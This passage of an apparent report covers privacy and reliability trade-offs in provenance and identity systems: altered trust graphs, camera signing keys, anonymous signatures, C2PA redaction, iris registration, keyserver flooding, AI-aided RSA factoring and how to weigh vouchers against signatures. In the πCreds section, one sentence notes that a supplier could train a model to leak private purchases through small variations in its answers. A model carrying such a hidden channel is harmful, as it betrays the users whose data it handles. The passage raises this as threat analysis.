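One remedy is to publish a map that changes individual links but keeps the overall shape. *Preserving Link Privacy in Social Network Based Systems* (2012) does this with random walks. To hide Nadia's link to Omar, the method starts a short random walk at Omar. If the walk ends at Yusuf, the published map links Nadia to Yusuf instead. Longer walks hide the real links better but distort the map more.

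Surprisingly, this need not make fakes harder to detect. *LinkMirage* (2015) tested SybilLimit on altered maps, where the number of fakes an attacker can insert is

S = g′ · w′,

with g′ the number of attack edges and w′ the length of the random walks. The number of attack edges stayed about the same. Shorter walks were enough to reach any given rate of wrongly rejected honest users, so the limit on fakes fell. With 5 attack edges, for example, cutting the walks from 20 steps to 10 would lower the limit from 100 fakes to 50.

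The altered map still reveals a good deal. In data from Google+, a measure of how clearly the network divides into communities fell only from 0.605 to 0.603 under the stronger of two settings. This helps Sybil defences, but it would also help police who know three members of a banned union find the rest. Whoever alters the map must also hold the true one. Nadia can't use a fictional link to decide whether Uma's key is genuine, so the method suits statistical tests better than PGP's chains of signatures.

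### Ratings and receipts

Public ratings can expose transactions. Anduin can find buyers with similar habits only because anyone can read who paid whom. Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers' wallets by tracing where each wallet's first money came from, and the same method could link the wallet an honest person uses for medical services to the one they use for work.

*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials that draw on private records without publishing them. Suppose Alice has bought espresso equipment for years and wants to show that her coffee reviews come from experience. A program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) logs in to her shopping account and downloads her purchase history. A language model in the TEE assesses her expertise, and the TEE signs the result. Readers see the assessment and where the data came from, but not the purchases.

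Alice now has to trust the TEE with her login. She also has to trust the model, because its supplier could train it to reveal a compromising purchase through small variations in its answers. Allowing fewer possible answers limits this leak. A score from 1 to 10 can reveal at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while a written assessment could reveal far more. Readers can no longer inspect the purchases themselves, so they may not notice when someone has bought things just to look like an expert. When Breckenridge and colleagues tested this on real Amazon data, a modest budget noticeably changed the score.

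### One camera, many pictures

Jang's proposed camera signs every picture with a key unique to the device. If a photographer posts wedding pictures under their own name and protest pictures anonymously, and both sets carry the same public key, anyone can connect them. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) warns that this could endanger journalists and considers two alternatives.

One way to protect users' privacy is to put the same key in many devices. The FIDO Alliance's standards for login devices call for batches of at least 100,000, so that a key reveals little about its user. But if cameras shared keys this way and someone extracted a key to sign fakes, nobody could tell which camera it came from. Revoking the key would also discredit the pictures from every other camera in the batch.

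The second is to give each camera its own set of keys. *On-Device Watermarking* prefers this option because a stolen key then affects only one camera. How much privacy it gives depends on the size of the set. Suppose the camera chooses one of ten keys at random for each picture. If the photographer has published 20 pictures under their own name, the chance that an anonymous one shares a key with at least one of them is

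1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

With 1,000 keys, the chance falls to about 2%.

The Pixel 10 avoids the problem by using each key for only one picture. Google (2025) says that a phone can get certificates without a user account, and that Google's certification authority doesn't log IP addresses that could connect a certificate to a user. It tells users that not even Google could use the credentials to link their pictures. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, objects that an issuer can always recognise a certificate it has issued. Both points can be right, because the separate keys stop outsiders from linking pictures, while protection from Google depends on what Google records.

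Google's records also affect revocation. When a phone is caught signing fakes, the authority can revoke all of that phone's certificates only if it knows which ones they are. It could also use that knowledge to trace an honest photographer.

### Signing as one of a group

Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, show a verifier that a member of a group signed something without revealing which member. Each member has a separate private key, but everyone checks the signatures against a single public key for the group. A group manager can identify the signer, so the group can expel a member who signs fakes. But the manager can also expose an honest witness, voluntarily or under a court order.

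Direct anonymous attestation, which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published in 2004 for TPMs, has no such manager. It uses the same calculation as service-specific pseudonyms,

N = g^k mod p,

with k now a secret inside the chip. The chip picks a new number g for each signature, whereas a pseudonym always uses the same g for a given service. Nobody can therefore link two signatures, and this includes the issuer.

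A verifier can still reject a chip whose secret has leaked. Suppose p is 23, the number 6 is on a list of stolen secrets, and a signature arrives with g = 5 and N = 8. The verifier divides 5^6 = 15,625 by 23 and gets a remainder of 8. The remainder matches N, so the verifier rejects the signature. A chip with the secret 7 would have produced N = 17 and passed.

This doesn't work if the thief keeps the secret private. Intel's variant, EPID, lets a verifier list a suspicious signature instead. Every chip then has to prove that it did not make that signature, which the chip that made it cannot do. The verifier can thus exclude a device without identifying it, so EPID would not help police find the forger. Each listed signature also requires another proof. Intel used EPID for its first TEEs and later moved to ordinary signatures with a certificate for each processor.

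### Checking a certificate exposes the viewer

Viewers also reveal information about themselves when they check online whether a certificate has been revoked. The query gives the issuer their IP address, the time of the check, and the certificate being checked. If the certificate belongs to a website, the issuer can tell which site they are visiting. According to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*, these queries also travel unencrypted, so anyone watching the network can read them.

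Let's Encrypt, a large certification authority for websites, stopped answering such queries in August 2025. Its *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025) explains that Let's Encrypt did not keep the information, but could have kept it by accident or been legally compelled to. It now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Someone who downloads the whole list and searches it on their own device doesn't reveal which entry they were looking for, but they may accept a certificate revoked since their last download.

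Validators can't use such lists for C2PA manifests, but C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes another private option. The signer can get a dated statement from the issuer that the certificate is valid and embed it in the manifest, so the viewer doesn't have to ask anyone. However, problems often come to light after signing. If Horshack's Nikon had embedded a statement when it signed the picture of the pug, the statement would have shown the certificate as still valid.

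### Names and places inside the file

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* reproduces a fictional scenario from a report by WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights. A documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs her editing software, which by default attaches her account details to every file she exports. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip to a press freedom organisation. She means to stay anonymous, but the clip carries her account details.

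C2PA's core standard doesn't require the filmmaker's name. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* states that since version 2.0, the assertions C2PA controls cannot contain explicit personal information. In the scenario, a separate identity extension adds the name, and the filmmaker has never opened the panel with the option to turn it off.

C2PA lets editors remove such details through redaction. The camera signs a list of hashes, one for each assertion. An editor can delete the assertion that holds the location but leave its hash in the list, so the camera's signature still verifies. A new manifest records the deletion, so viewers know something is missing. C2PA forbids redacting the record of edits or the hash that ties the manifest to the picture.

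A hash can reveal a location if there are few possible locations. Coordinates with four decimal places have about 4 million possible values in a city 20 kilometres across, and a computer can hash them all in seconds to find the match. The camera can prevent this by adding a random number to the location before hashing it. Leaving the location out of the signature also lets people remove it, but then anyone can change it, as Golaszewski and colleagues did on a Pixel.

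Redaction also removes evidence, since an investigator may need the location to show that an attack happened in a particular village. C2PA's guidance suggests encrypting sensitive assertions, or keeping the full manifest private and publishing a redacted one. A photographer could then give the full manifest to a court years later.

Copies of a manifest held elsewhere are harder to control. Young and colleagues recommend a watermark that leads to a stored manifest in case a website strips the original. The same watermark could expose an anonymous source if the stored manifest still contains a name they thought they had deleted. C2PA recommends, but does not require, that repositories let creators remove manifests or decide which ones the public can search.

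### Irises cannot be replaced

Nadia can replace a leaked key but not her irises. World says the Orb deletes its pictures after sending an encrypted copy to the user's phone. World still has to keep a code derived from each iris to detect repeat registrations.

Since 2024 World has split the iris codes into shares that separate organisations hold. In a simplified example, a computer working modulo 10 splits the number 7 into a random share, 4, and a second share, 3, which add up to 7. Either share could be part of any digit, so someone who sees only one learns nothing about the number. The organisations can compare a new iris with the stored ones by calculating on their shares, without reassembling any code. But if enough of them combined their shares, they could reconstruct the codes.

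Several regulators and courts have objected to how World collected its data or what it did with it:

- Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt in March 2024, after complaints that World had scanned minors, given people too little information and not let them withdraw consent.
- Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop in May 2024. The commissioner found the collection of face and iris images excessive and the retention period of up to ten years too long.
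- Bavaria's data protection authority, which leads on World for the EU, ordered it in December 2024 to set up a deletion procedure that complies with EU law and to erase some earlier records. World said it would appeal.
- Brazil's data protection authority barred World from paying people for scans in January 2025, because payment could interfere with free consent.
- Kenya's High Court ordered World in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. It found that World had not properly assessed the risks and had used payments to obtain consent.

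World could fix the problem with consent by recruiting people differently. Deletion is harder to reconcile with its aim of giving each person only one credential. If it erases everything derived from Nadia's irises at her request, she can register again and get a second one. World argues that its split codes are anonymous, in which case EU deletion rights would not apply to them. Whether they are anonymous is partly a legal question, but the system works only because the codes can still be used to recognise Nadia's eye.

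### The person behind the agent

An agent's requests can reveal more about the person it acts for than web browsing does. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to book a flight. The instructions might mention a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the person's employer doesn't know about. Different services can combine such details if they can tell that several agents work for the same person.

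Keller's delegation has the same problem. A supplier that sees the £500 spending limit may raise its price towards £500. Two suppliers that see the same Keller key can combine their records to work out how many valves the firm is buying. Flanagan points out that a service can often verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

A zero-knowledge proof could hide the limit from the supplier. Suppose the order comes to £450. Keller signs a sealed version of the limit, and the agent proves that the limit minus the price is a sum of powers of two, here 32 + 16 + 2 = 50. The proof allows at most 20 binary digits and requires each digit b to satisfy b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. The difference therefore can't be negative, so the supplier learns that the price is within the limit without learning the limit itself. Keller could also use a different pseudonym with each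 supplier.

But if Keller doesn't pay, the supplier needs to know whom to bill or sue. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. An escrow service could hold Keller's name and release it only in a dispute, but both parties would have to trust the service, much as members of a group trust the manager who can identify them.

Attestation can identify the principal indirectly. An AMD report normally includes the chip's identifier, and if someone runs an agent on their own server, that identifier could link the agent's visits to different services. Hiding the identifier would protect the owner's privacy but disable TEE Anchor, which needs it to check whose building the machine is in.

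### Witnesses who can't give their names

Privacy and proof are hardest to reconcile for people who record abuses. They need viewers to believe the recording, but they may face prison or worse if anyone learns who made it. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) reports that people dismissing real footage of atrocities as fake is a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. An unsigned recording is safer for the person who made it but easier to dismiss. An opinion piece in The Hill argues that someone documenting human rights abuses in Ukraine cannot be required to publish their name and exact location, and must be able to blur faces.

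A newspaper can vouch for the witness by checking the original recording, removing the witness's manifest and signing the published version with its own key, which C2PA's guidance allows. However, the newspaper may know the witness's name, which a court can order it to disclose. Some organisations would rather not know who the source is. In one of Paquin's examples, a news agency wants to show that a picture came from one of its photographers without being able to tell which one.

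Paquin has built prototypes of two solutions. The first uses BBS signatures, which support anonymous credentials. The agency signs a list of facts about the photographer, such as name, employer and expiry date. The photographer's software can then prove that the agency signed the list while revealing only the employer, and nobody can link one proof to another. C2PA would have to change its standard to accept these signatures.

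The second approach starts with an ordinary signed file and replaces the certificate with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that nobody has changed the picture and that a trusted authority issued a certificate that was valid when the photographer anonymised the file. It hides the certificate's serial number and public key. Existing cameras could keep signing as they do now, but current validators can't read the anonymised file. If the authority later discovers that the camera was signing fakes, it can revoke the certificate, but viewers won't know that the picture depended on that certificate.

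*Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) proposes collecting less information. Its registry holds only hashes of pictures and approximate times, so a viewer can check that a registered device made a picture without learning which device. But if the system lets people look up past submissions, someone who gains access to the validator's internal records could also use the submission server's transaction numbers to help identify the device.

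Even a perfectly anonymous signature may not hide who made a recording. In another WITNESS scenario that Techdirt reproduces, an organisation leaves its name off footage from a conflict zone but signs its other work openly with the same unusual tool. So few people in the region use that tool that the footage can be traced to the organisation. A recording can also expose its maker if it shows where they stood or if only three people were in the room.

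WITNESS has asked for legal and institutional safeguards as well as better cryptography. In comments on the EU's draft code for labelling AI-generated content, WITNESS (2026) asked that provenance data contain no personally identifiable information by default, and that any necessary personal data be kept to a minimum, not centralised, and controlled by the appropriate data controllers and rights-holders. In its July 2026 report on C2PA and surveillance, WITNESS examines seven adversarial scenarios and calls for red lines to be set before the systems become widespread.

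Some of these safeguards exist on paper. WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* quotes guiding principles under which the standard must not require anyone's identity and must let people remove sensitive information. In *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025) describe a WITNESS-led assessment for C2PA that lists 38 potential harms. They acknowledge that companies don't have to follow the accompanying guidance. The WITNESS report also warns that a government could require journalists to register their identities before publishing signed work, without changing the standard.

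Anonymous signatures would give witnesses little protection from such a law, because the government could refuse to recognise the signatures. Where the law allows them, an agency that can't identify a dishonest photographer can't revoke only that person's credential, and may have to withdraw the one its whole group shares. That drawback seems worth accepting for people in serious danger, because an agency that can identify every photographer may have to disclose the names of honest ones.

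The table shows who can learn what under the main methods.

| Method | Verifiers and the public | Issuer or operator |
|---|---|---|
| Public web of trust | Who signed whose key, and when | The same |
| Altered trust map | Communities, but few reliable links | The true links |
| Public payments and ratings | Which accounts dealt with each other | The same |
| Unique camera key | Which pictures share a camera | Which camera it was |
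| One key per picture | No link between pictures | Possibly which device asked for the certificate |
| Group signature | That some member signed | Which member signed |
| Direct anonymous attestation | That some approved device signed | No more than the public |
| Online revocation query | Network observers may see the query | Which certificate someone checked, and from where |
| Downloaded revocation list | Which certificates the issuer has revoked | Who downloaded the list, but not what they looked up |
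| Iris registration | A pseudonym for each service | Whether the same eye has registered before |
| Ordinary signed delegation | The agent's principal and limits | The same, if a service issues the token |

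## How do the two methods hold up at large scale?

The organisation in WITNESS's conflict-zone scenario was easy to identify because few people nearby used the same signing tool, and it would have been safer if the tool had been common. How common vouching or hardware proofs can become depends on the resources each use takes and how many people and devices they can cover. Wider use also lets a single failure do more damage.

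### Vouching takes people's time

A computer can sign a PGP key in a fraction of a second, but the signer first has to find out whose key it is. Suppose each check takes ten minutes, and everyone needs signatures from three marginally trusted introducers, as under GnuPG's default rule. A network of a million people would then need 3 million checks. These would take 500,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 250 people, and some checks would have to be repeated whenever people replace their keys.

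Most PGP users never took part in the web of trust. Wolf Iszaevich (2025), in *A certificate-poisoning-resistant protocol for the synchronization of Web of Trust networks*, reports that the public keyservers, which are online directories of PGP keys, held 5,217,474 keys on November 15, 2018. Of these, 84% had no signature from anyone except their owner. Only about 60,000 keys, just over 1%, were in the "strong set", the largest group in which a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other.

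The percentage is low partly because the servers keep decades of expired and forgotten keys. Wolf Iszaevich also cites an estimate of 550,000 active users in 2018. The strong set would have covered at most 11% of them, even if each of its keys belonged to a different active user. Members of the set also did not automatically accept one another's keys.

Small keyrings avoid this problem because a few administrators can review every key. At the Linux kernel's recent rate of seven new keys in two weeks, the administrators would review about 180 a year. Admitting a million people in a year would take about 5,500 times as much work. Payment-based ratings need less attention because the payments happen anyway.

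People also take shortcuts when checking is tedious. PGP users long identified keys by the last eight characters of a 40-character fingerprint. In the Evil32 experiment, researchers generated a lookalike with the same last eight characters for every key in the strong set, then copied the original keys' pattern of signatures onto the lookalikes. Cheng and Friedman had described this attack in theory. It could not fool anyone who followed a chain of signatures from their own key, but someone who searched for the eight characters would find two plausible keys.

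### Flooding the keyservers

Uploading a signature takes far less effort than checking a key. In the summer of 2019, an attacker exploited this to damage the keys of two prominent members of the PGP community, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. The attacker signed each key with nearly 150,000 throwaway keys and uploaded the signatures to the keyservers. The victims' keys grew from at most a few hundred kilobytes to tens of megabytes. GnuPG slowed down severely when processing them and could corrupt a user's collection of keys.

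The servers accepted signatures from anyone, because a web of trust has no authority that decides who may vouch. They also had no way to delete anything. Each server regularly compared its collection with others and copied whatever it lacked, so if one operator removed the junk, another server would send it back. The designers did this deliberately, so that no government could remove a key by pressuring an operator.

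The junk signatures did harm because there were so many of them, and software had to read them before it could ignore them. They did not make any false key valid, since nobody trusted the keys behind them. A victim could recover only by switching to a new key and collecting signatures again, with an identity check for each. Kahn Gillmor also described a more dangerous version of the attack. If a thief has stolen a key and its owner has revoked it, the thief can flood it with signatures so that other people's software fails to download the revocation.

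GnuPG's developers responded by making the program ignore other people's signatures on keys it gets from keyservers, unless the user changes the setting. This protected users, but it also stopped the servers from distributing the signatures that a web of trust needs. The servers' main shared address closed in June 2021, after further attacks and legal trouble over privacy rules that require personal data to be deleted.

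Wolf Iszaevich proposes that servers publish a signature only if the key's owner has countersigned it. A test version kept out junk signatures without a central authority. But the owner would then control which signatures appear, so the servers would need another rule for signers who want to withdraw a signature the owner would rather keep.

### What hardware proofs cost

Machines do the repeated work of producing and checking hardware proofs. A server can typically produce an attestation in milliseconds, and checking it is about as fast unless the verifier has to fetch certificates. Keller's purchasing agent doesn't need a new attestation for every order, because once a report has tied the agent's key to its software, the agent can sign thousands of orders with that key. The supplier can ask for a fresh report whenever it wants newer evidence about the machine.

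Running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) also slows it down. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without a TEE on a server with eight Nvidia B200 graphics chips. With well-configured software, the TEE slowed inference by less than 1% on one chip, about 1.5% on four and about 3% on eight. Training on eight chips was 10% to 13% slower, because the chips exchange a lot of data and have to encrypt it all.

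Standard software did much worse, with losses of 30% to 40%. Most of the delay came from sending instructions from the processor to the graphics chip through an encrypted channel, which raised the time per instruction from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test that sent 181 instructions separately, the protected version took 6.4 milliseconds and the unprotected one 2.6. Sending them as a single batch almost eliminated the difference, with 2.59 milliseconds against 2.50. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the slowdown is small, but they explain the measurements in enough detail for others to repeat them.

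Zero-knowledge proofs don't need a trusted chip to do the calculation, but they are much more expensive. In *VerITAS* (2024), Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh proved edits to 30-megapixel photographs. For pictures signed by a device with little computing power, such as a camera, each proof took just over 13 minutes and cost about $0.54 in rented computing. If the signer had enough computing power to prepare the picture differently, a proof took just over three minutes and cost $0.13. A newspaper could afford this for its front page, but a platform that handled 100 million pictures a day would pay $13 million a day even at the lower price.

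Proofs of inference take similar amounts of time. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) proving a calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. A graphics chip normally does that calculation in around a second. Faster proof systems have appeared since, but a TEE's slowdown of a few per cent is still far easier to accept for routine use.

### Which pictures carry credentials?

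Signed pictures are not yet common, although signing one takes little computing power. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo from its own camera app, but Samsung's Galaxy S25, from 2025, adds Content Credentials only to pictures that its AI tools have edited. According to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, Sony has opened its verification service to individual photographers, but they have to buy a licence.

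Apple joined in September 2026 with Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a camera mode that signs the pixel data at the sensor. Apple's cloud service then develops the picture and signs the result. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomes the feature because he and his colleagues at WITNESS have wanted something similar on every camera for more than a decade. But Apple uses its own signature instead of C2PA's trust list, so a validator needs to support both systems.

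| Device or service | What it does |
|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Signs every photo from its own camera app |
| iPhone 18 Pro | Signs photos taken in one mode, under Apple's own system |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Adds credentials to pictures edited with its AI tools |
| Sony cameras | Sign still pictures on compatible models, with a licence |
| Nikon Z6 III | Can sign, but Nikon has suspended the service |
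| Cloudflare | Lets websites keep credentials when it resizes their pictures |
| YouTube | Can label a video as "captured with a camera" |

Many platforms discard credentials when they recompress a file, and others keep them but don't show them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. Kodera (2026), in an ITmedia article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, reports that television broadcasters in Japan cannot send credentials over the air.

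These gaps determine how much a viewer can learn from a missing credential. Suppose cameras sign 5% of genuine pictures, and 20% of the signed ones still have their credentials when a viewer sees them. Then 1% of genuine pictures arrive with a credential and 99% without. If fakes never have one, the likelihood ratio for a picture without a credential is 0.99 / 1 = 0.99, so the missing credential should barely lower the viewer's confidence that the picture is genuine.

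A missing credential is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when the viewer knows its supposed source normally includes one. Suppose a news agency signs 95% of the pictures on its website, and nothing there removes the credentials. If a picture is presented as coming from that website but has no credential, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 1 = 0.05, which cuts the odds that it is genuine by a factor of 20. For pictures in general, credentials are more useful for supporting real footage than for exposing fakes, and Kodera reports that C2PA's role is shifting in that direction.

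### How far a failure spreads

If Omar signs a false key, Nadia and others who trust him may accept it, but people with different introducers are unaffected. A hardware failure can have much wider effects. The attack on AMD's Milan processors cast doubt on reports from the whole generation, including servers that nobody had attacked. According to heise online's *Photo news*, Nikon switched off verification for all its cameras after a flaw in one model. *Photo news* says that few fake photos probably resulted, partly because so few people used the system.

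Phones are now a larger concern. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated image that C2PA's checks identify as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has C2PA's highest current security rating. Google issues certificates to the app only after the phone attests that it started genuine software, but someone who takes control of the phone later can make the app sign any file.

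In August 2026, ready-made tools could take control of fully updated Pixel phones in this way. Updates can fix software flaws, but Buchanan also describes cheap attacks on the hardware of existing Android devices that no update can realistically prevent. Viewers can't tell from a valid signature whether the phone was compromised, so honest owners' pictures lose credibility too.

The average harm from relying on one manufacturer may still be the same as with vouching. Suppose 1,000 introducers each have 100 people relying on them, while 100,000 people rely on one manufacturer. If each introducer and the manufacturer have a 1% chance of failing in a year, an average of 1,000 people are misled per year in both cases. About ten introducers fail in a typical year, and each misleads 100 people. The manufacturer will probably go decades without a failure and then mislead everyone at once. It is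 also a more tempting target, though it can afford better protection.

People are more likely to notice a large failure, but repairing it can be slow. In 2011, attackers used the Dutch certification authority DigiNotar to create a false certificate for Google's websites, and the certificate then appeared on connections in Iran. Browser makers had to remove DigiNotar from the list of trust anchors on every device. When the Chinese authority WoSign broke the rules several years later, the main browser makers took more than 18 months to drop it, because many legitimate websites still depended on its certificates.

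Once Nadia knows about Omar's mistake, she can stop trusting him in a minute. But PGP keeps trust settings private, so her decision doesn't warn anyone else. A web of trust can also have one party that many people rely on, like a large manufacturer. The kernel project tells users to give Torvalds's key full trust, so anyone who stole that key could mislead most people who follow the instructions.

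### AI and codebreaking

PGP vouchers, camera credentials and attestation reports are all digital signatures, so breaking an algorithm they share would damage both methods. AI recently helped set two records in factoring, the problem RSA's security depends on. Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit number, on September 3, 2026 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Weis (2026) used Claude to factor an 896-bit number and published the factors sixteen days after Lu's announcement, in *RSA-896*.

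Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means roughly 1,100 chips were running at once. The work needed to factor a number n by the best published method grows approximately as

exp(1.923 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. An organisation with 10,000 of these GPUs could do that in about a month if memory and communication didn't slow the work down. A 2,048-bit number, the smallest size that NIST now allows for signatures, takes about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. That is a trillion GPU-years, so Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considers it out of reach for ordinary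 computers.

This estimate would be wrong if someone found a much better method. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 seem to lie elsewhere. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin points out that the US National Security Agency still accepts RSA, which suggests that AI has not made factoring fundamentally easier. Like Valsorda, Bellovin concludes that some elliptic curves are no longer strong enough.

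If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, the damage would affect both vouching and hardware attestation. Intel's attestation reports use P-256, while AMD's use P-384, a larger curve that Valsorda thinks may be adequate for now. The kernel project's PGP guide recommends Ed25519, another 256-bit curve, for developers' signing keys. The agency's list of algorithms to look for also includes pairing-based cryptography. The BBS signatures in Paquin's anonymous credentials are pairing-based, as are many compact zero-knowledge proofs.

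On December 2, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, which oversee US cybersecurity, said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests this wording would fit an attack that works but is still too expensive for most organisations.

### Moving to new signatures

The main replacement for existing signature schemes is ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards. NIST (2026) remains confident in these standards after assessing Anthropic's separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures ML-DSA depends on. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a site that monitors attacks on RSA, NIST had planned to phase out RSA-2048 from 2030 and disallow it by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

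The urgency differs between encryption and signatures. An attacker can record an encrypted message today and read it after the algorithm breaks. A broken signature algorithm lets the attacker forge new signatures for as long as anyone accepts them, but it doesn't reveal old secrets. Valsorda therefore warns that authentication becomes secure only when no vulnerable trust anchor remains. If a validator accepts both ML-DSA and the weaker P-256, a forger can use P-256. Rejecting P-256 prevents this, but it also rejects genuine pictures from every older camera that supports nothing else.

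Old photographs need separate protection. Someone who breaks P-256 in 2035 could calculate a 2026 camera's private key from its public certificate, then sign a fake and date it 2026. To guard against this, an archive can hash each genuine picture together with its signature and get the hash timestamped now with an ML-DSA signature. The forger could not get a 2026 timestamp for the fake.

The new signatures are also larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. This makes little difference to a photo of several megabytes, but a PGP key with 100 vouchers would need 242 kilobytes for the signatures instead of 6.4.

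For a web of trust, the greater burden is again on people's time. In a discussion started by the Linux developer Foxboron, one participant wrote that many maintainers had not changed their signing keys in more than ten years. Debian set a deadline and removed 1,024-bit keys from its keyring at the start of 2015. Developers who had not yet collected enough signatures on a longer key could no longer upload software.

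A manufacturer can give millions of phones new keys through an update if their chips support the new algorithm. Otherwise, it has to replace the chips. PGP users can change algorithms on an ordinary computer, and they don't have to meet anyone to verify the new key if they sign it with their old key while that key is still trusted.

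## How should signatures and vouchers be weighed together?

When someone signs a new PGP key with an old one, both keys depend on the same original identity check, so treating them as two separate pieces of evidence counts that check twice. The same mistake is easy to make with ten matching reviews, or with a signed photo that the photographer's colleagues also vouch for. To avoid it, a verifier has to estimate how likely it is that one person or fault produced all the evidence.

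### Ten vouchers, one fabricator

Suppose a picture of a collapsed bridge appears online, and ten people who were nearby could confirm that it is genuine. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. If the picture is genuine, each person confirms it with probability h = 0.9. If it is fake, each wrongly confirms it with probability f = 0.1. One confirmation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the ten people decide independently, the ratio for all n = 10 confirmations is

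LR = (h / f)^n = 9^10 ≈ 3.5 billion.

Now suppose that whoever makes a fake has a probability q = 0.05 of also controlling all ten accounts, and makes every one of them confirm it. Ten confirmations of a fake can then arise in two ways. Either the forger supplies them all, or ten separate people make the same mistake, which has probability f^n. The ratio becomes

LR = h^n / (q + (1 − q)·f^n).

The numerator is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the denominator is 0.05 plus roughly one ten-billionth, so the ratio is about 7, not 3.5 billion. The ratio can never exceed 1/q, which is 20 here, because the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least q.

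| Vouchers, all favourable | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 5% chance of one fabricator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 729 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 7.0 |
| 20 | 12 billion billion | 2.4 |
| 30 | More than 10^28 | 0.8 |

Beyond three vouchers, more agreement makes the picture less credible. Honest people sometimes fail to reply or remember things differently, so all 30 of 30 people would confirm a genuine picture only about 4% of the time, while a forger with 30 accounts can produce 30 confirmations every time. This inference depends on knowing how many people could have answered. A careful forger would also leave a few accounts silent, so a few missing confirmations are only weak evidence that the picture is genuine.

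Reducing q helps far more than collecting vouchers. If personhood credentials or payments made it ten times harder to control all ten accounts, q would fall to 0.005 and the ratio would rise from 7 to about 70. In a rating system where q was 0.5, ratings could at most double the odds, however many there were. The ERC-8004 registries may be closer to this second case, since suspected Sybils wrote over 90% of the ratings on two of the three blockchains studied. Formulas that treat every path of vouchers as independent, such as the one in *NostrAgent*, leave q out.

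### Adding a signature

The same method works for a signature. Suppose that 60% of genuine pictures of this kind reach the viewer with a valid camera signature, and that 1% of forgeries do, perhaps because the forger photographed a screen or took over a phone. A valid signature has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.01 = 60. A missing one has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.4, so it cuts the odds that the picture is genuine by more than half.

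If the odds that the picture is genuine start at 1 to 10, and the vouchers and the signature are independent of each other, the results are:

| Evidence | Odds that the picture is genuine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |
| Ten vouchers, signature not checked | 0.7 to 1 | 41% |
| Ten vouchers, no signature | 0.28 to 1 | 22% |
| Valid signature, vouchers not checked | 6 to 1 | 86% |
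| Ten vouchers and a valid signature | 42 to 1 | 98% |

Neither kind of evidence alone raises the odds above 10 to 1, but together they raise them to 42 to 1. That figure assumes a forger who has obtained a signature is no more likely than any other forger to control the vouchers. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, the ten people all worked for the news agency that owned the camera, because an intruder in the agency's systems could then sign the picture and post from all ten accounts.

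If the two failures were independent, a forgery would have both the fabricated vouchers and a signature with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Now suppose that one forged signature in five comes from an intruder who also controls the vouchers. Such intrusions have a probability of 0.002, and separate failures add about 0.0004, for a total of about 0.0024. A genuine picture has both kinds of evidence with probability 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21. The combined ratio is 0.21 / 0.0024, or about 88, and the odds fall from 42 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

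If half of all forged signatures came from such intruders, the odds would be only 4 to 1, lower than with the signature alone. The vouchers would then count against the picture, because about half of all signed forgeries would have ten confirmations, compared with only 35% of genuine pictures.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends grouping signals that share an issuer, a source of training data or a vulnerability, and assessing each group as a whole. Two detectors trained on the same pictures should not count as independent evidence, and neither should two records from one authority. Signals support each other best when they cover different stages of a picture's history. By this standard, a statement from a passer-by unconnected to the photographer adds more to a camera's signature than a statement from the photographer's employer does.

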